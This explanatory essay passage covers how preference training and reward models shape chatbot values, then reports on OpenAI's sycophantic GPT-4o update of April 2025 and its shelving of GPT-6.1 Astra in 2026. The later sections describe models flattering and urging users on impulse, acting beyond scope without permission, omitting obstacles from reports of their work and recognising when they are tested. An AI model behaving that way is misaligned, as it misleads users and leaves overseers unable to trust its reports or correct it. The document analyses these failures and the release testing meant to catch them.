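The developers of a chatbot train it on people's judgements of its answers and then release it with fixed weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Users' messages don't change those weights until the developers train an update. This resembles the apprenticeship game, except that the learning and deployment phases repeat. OpenAI added the model GPT-4o to its chatbot ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates within a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each deployment phase therefore lasted between two and three months on average.

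### Turning comparisons into a reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it in two further stages, which *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are good responses to a range of prompts. In the second stage, preference optimisation, people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model that gives every response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) follows the standard practice of treating these people as noisily rational, with β = 1. The developers look for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

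In the most common version of the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − κ · KL(model, reference)

The reference is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the new model's responses have moved from the reference model's. If training reaches the maximum, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/κ). Suppose only two responses are possible, and the reference model gives the second a probability of 10%. If the reward model scores the second response 1 point higher, its probability rises to 23% with κ = 1 and to almost 100% with κ = 0.1. The penalty is one way to limit how far a system optimises an objective that may be incomplete.

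### Where the comparison with a robot fails

The formula for the new probabilities looks like Bayes' rule, but it gives probabilities of responses, not of values of θ. A model that gives two responses equal probability may have learned that people like both equally, or nothing about either. The reward model doesn't distinguish these cases, because it gives each response one score and no measure of uncertainty. The developers therefore lack the belief over θ that the test for demonstration sufficiency samples from. Some researchers do fit Bayesian reward models or combine several reward models. Oprea and Bâra note that combining them makes the scores more robust but leaves blind spots that training can exploit.

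A robot in the office also serves one person, while a reward model pools the judgements of many. Suppose 70% of people always prefer a short answer to some question and 30% always prefer a detailed one. The best-fitting scores for the two answers differ by 0.85, as they would for a single person who picked the short answer 70% of the time. A model that optimises these scores strongly will give everyone the short answer, and the 30% will be worse off every time. According to Oprea and Bâra, people who compare responses do disagree in such ways, with some favouring detailed explanations, some favouring strict refusals of risky requests, and others preferring that the model redirect the user helpfully.

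Oprea and Bâra fitted reward models based on ten different language models to a public set of comparisons. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding four simple features, such as the length and toxicity of a response, raised the best score to 0.84, so disagreement between people can't explain the whole shortfall.

A chatbot can get more information about its user's preferences during deployment than the robot can. A user who wants more detail can ask for it, and the model can change its next answer although its weights stay the same. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and says each of them can adjust it with custom instructions. In this respect a conversation is closer to the full assistance game than to the apprenticeship version. But the model learned how to respond to instructions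 during training, and its responses may not be consistent with Bayes' rule. New evidence about a user can also make the answers worse. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes increased its tendency to flatter them, though the company had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

### Which stage sets the values

Bhatia and colleagues tested how much each stage of training changes the values a model expresses. They prepared 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. At intervals during training, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications, with 92% agreement. They defined a model's "value" on a topic as its average probability of each stance.

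They trained four small models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and chatbots, raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The models had picked up the slant of the examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

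Preference optimisation on two widely used datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues compared three algorithms: PPO, which here uses a reward model and the penalty above; DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons; and SIMPO, a simpler relative of DPO that has no reference model. With one of the datasets, the share of supportive answers changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SIMPO |
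|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

They describe the effect as minimal or absent, but the last row shows a rise of 27 points, which is larger than the 15 that Alpaca produced on immigration. The results support the weaker claim that preference optimisation with common datasets usually preserves the pattern that fine-tuning set.

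A likely reason is that the preferred and rejected responses in both datasets mostly took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style, so the comparisons contained little evidence about values. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write a supportive and an opposed response to each of 9,453 prompts, then labelled one side as preferred throughout. When the supportive responses were preferred, DPO shifted the smaller Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SIMPO by 15, while PPO had no effect. When the opposed responses were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway. PPO's penalty had kept the model close to its reference, and a smaller penalty allowed larger shifts.

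In the terms of the apprenticeship game, the models learned most of their values from the demonstrations. But developers use datasets like WildChat and Alpaca mainly to teach a model to follow instructions, and the WildChat responses came from an earlier model, GPT-3.5. The neutral answers therefore reflect GPT-3.5's habits at least as much as anyone's preferences. Large commercial models go through longer and more varied training, so each stage may shape their values to a different degree. However, Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern for the safety properties of Google's Gemini.

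### What new comparisons refresh

Oprea and Bâra describe a shift from training the reward model once, at the start, to retraining it repeatedly. In each round, the current language model writes new responses, people compare them, and developers refit the reward model before training the language model further.

This gives the reward model evidence about the kind of response the language model now writes, which may be unlike anything in the earlier comparisons. It also brings in people's current judgements, provided that people, rather than an old reward model, label the new comparisons.

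Old comparisons can still outweigh new ones. Suppose people preferred a formal response in 80% of 80,000 old comparisons, but now prefer a casual one in 80% of 20,000 new comparisons. The formal response is still preferred in 68% of the combined set. Unless developers give recent comparisons more weight, they would need as many new comparisons as old ones to reach a tie.

New comparisons also don't change the fine-tuning examples. If the new pairs differ only in style, the results from Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the model will keep most of the stances it learned from those examples, even if people's views have changed. A user whose version has last spring's weights gets no benefit from any of this until the next release.

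### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

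The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose a candid response scores 0.4 higher than a flattering one on the main signal and 0.4 lower on each new signal. If one change moves a fifth of the total weight from the main signal to a new one, the candid response still leads by 0.24. After three such changes, the flattering response leads by 0.08, even though testing each change separately would reveal no problem.

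OpenAI did test the combined update before releasing it:

- Automated evaluations, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- Some of the experts who tried the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off.
- In a trial with a small share of users (an A/B test), the results seemed to show that people liked the new version.

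No test measured sycophancy. The experts had doubts, but the users approved. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

Like the criterion of improvement over an existing policy, the trial compared the new version with the old one. But it measured ratings, choices between responses and patterns of use, which are not the same as value under users' preferences. Suppose that 55% of ratings for the new version were positive, against 50% for the old one, with 10,000 ratings each. The difference would be about seven standard errors, so chance could hardly explain it. A larger trial would make the result more certain but would not show whether the advice was good. OpenAI itself concluded that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

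One would expect a model to influence users through flattery when each response is rewarded separately, because training then rewards anything that pleases the user immediately. It provides little incentive for reward lock-in, which increases reward only later.

A mechanism outside the model limited the damage. OpenAI monitored how people used the update and could restore the old version without depending on the new one to comply, much as Carey recommends for a robot's off switch. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates.

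### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

By 2026, OpenAI's models were working through long tasks with software tools, and the limits a user sets on such a task are evidence about θ that arrives during deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, whether it deceives the user when its search tool is broken, and whether it exploits a honeypot (a planted temptation) while working on difficult problems. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a separate internal benchmark that included risks such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely. This relative figure doesn't give the size of the remaining risk, which also depends on how often the earlier model failed. If that model failed in 10% of cases, the new one would fail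 in 1.1%. Unless the benchmark weighted failures by severity, it would also count a deleted database the same as a minor slip.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse, and on 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short.

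Jain described a trade-off between these results, the same one a robot faces when every question it asks has a downside. Tests of scope are more practical here than tests of regret, because developers can write down a limit and check whether the model crossed it without knowing θ. Accurate reporting also matters because, in Carey and Everitt's terms, a user who receives a false account of the work can't be vigilant, and so won't know when to stop it.

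OpenAI continued to release related models. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, repeats several of the named tests, including those on warnings and the honeypot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the decision to shelve 6.1.

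OpenAI had not clearly solved the reporting problem in the new model. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6 Astra is the model released in September, not the shelved one, so the comparison doesn't show how much OpenAI had repaired between the shelved model and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results overstate how well it will behave with users.

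### Release tests and regret

| | Demonstration sufficiency | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | regret for each sampled θ | test scores, expert impressions, users' ratings and behaviour | staying within scope, accurate reporting |
| Compared with | the best policy for that θ | mainly the previous version | OpenAI's own standard and the previous version |
| Stated threshold | ε, at confidence α | none | a "bar", with no figure |
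| Decision | deploy or keep learning | released, then withdrawn | not released |

By OpenAI's account, neither decision relied on a bound on regret under users' preferences or came with a date for retesting. In the process it described, OpenAI tests again when it has a new model, not when time has passed or its users have changed. Monitoring after release can still reveal a problem, as it did within days in April 2025.

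A bound on how much users lose compared with the previous version is more realistic than a direct bound on regret, which would be hard to obtain because nobody can compute the best possible response to an open-ended question. The calculation that needed 59 samples of θ also works with 59 users chosen at random. If developers could measure each user's loss from the update, the largest of the 59 losses would be an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the loss of at least 95% of all users. Unlike an average rating, this bound would also reflect a minority whom the update made much worse off.

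The loss is hard to measure. Using immediate ratings would repeat the mistake of April 2025. OpenAI said it would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help identify advice that people come to regret. But later ratings can also reflect the model's influence, as Bob's did.

Such a result would also need an expiry date. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A version that passed in 2024, when tested on the questions people were asking then, could have become harmful by 2025 without any change to its weights.
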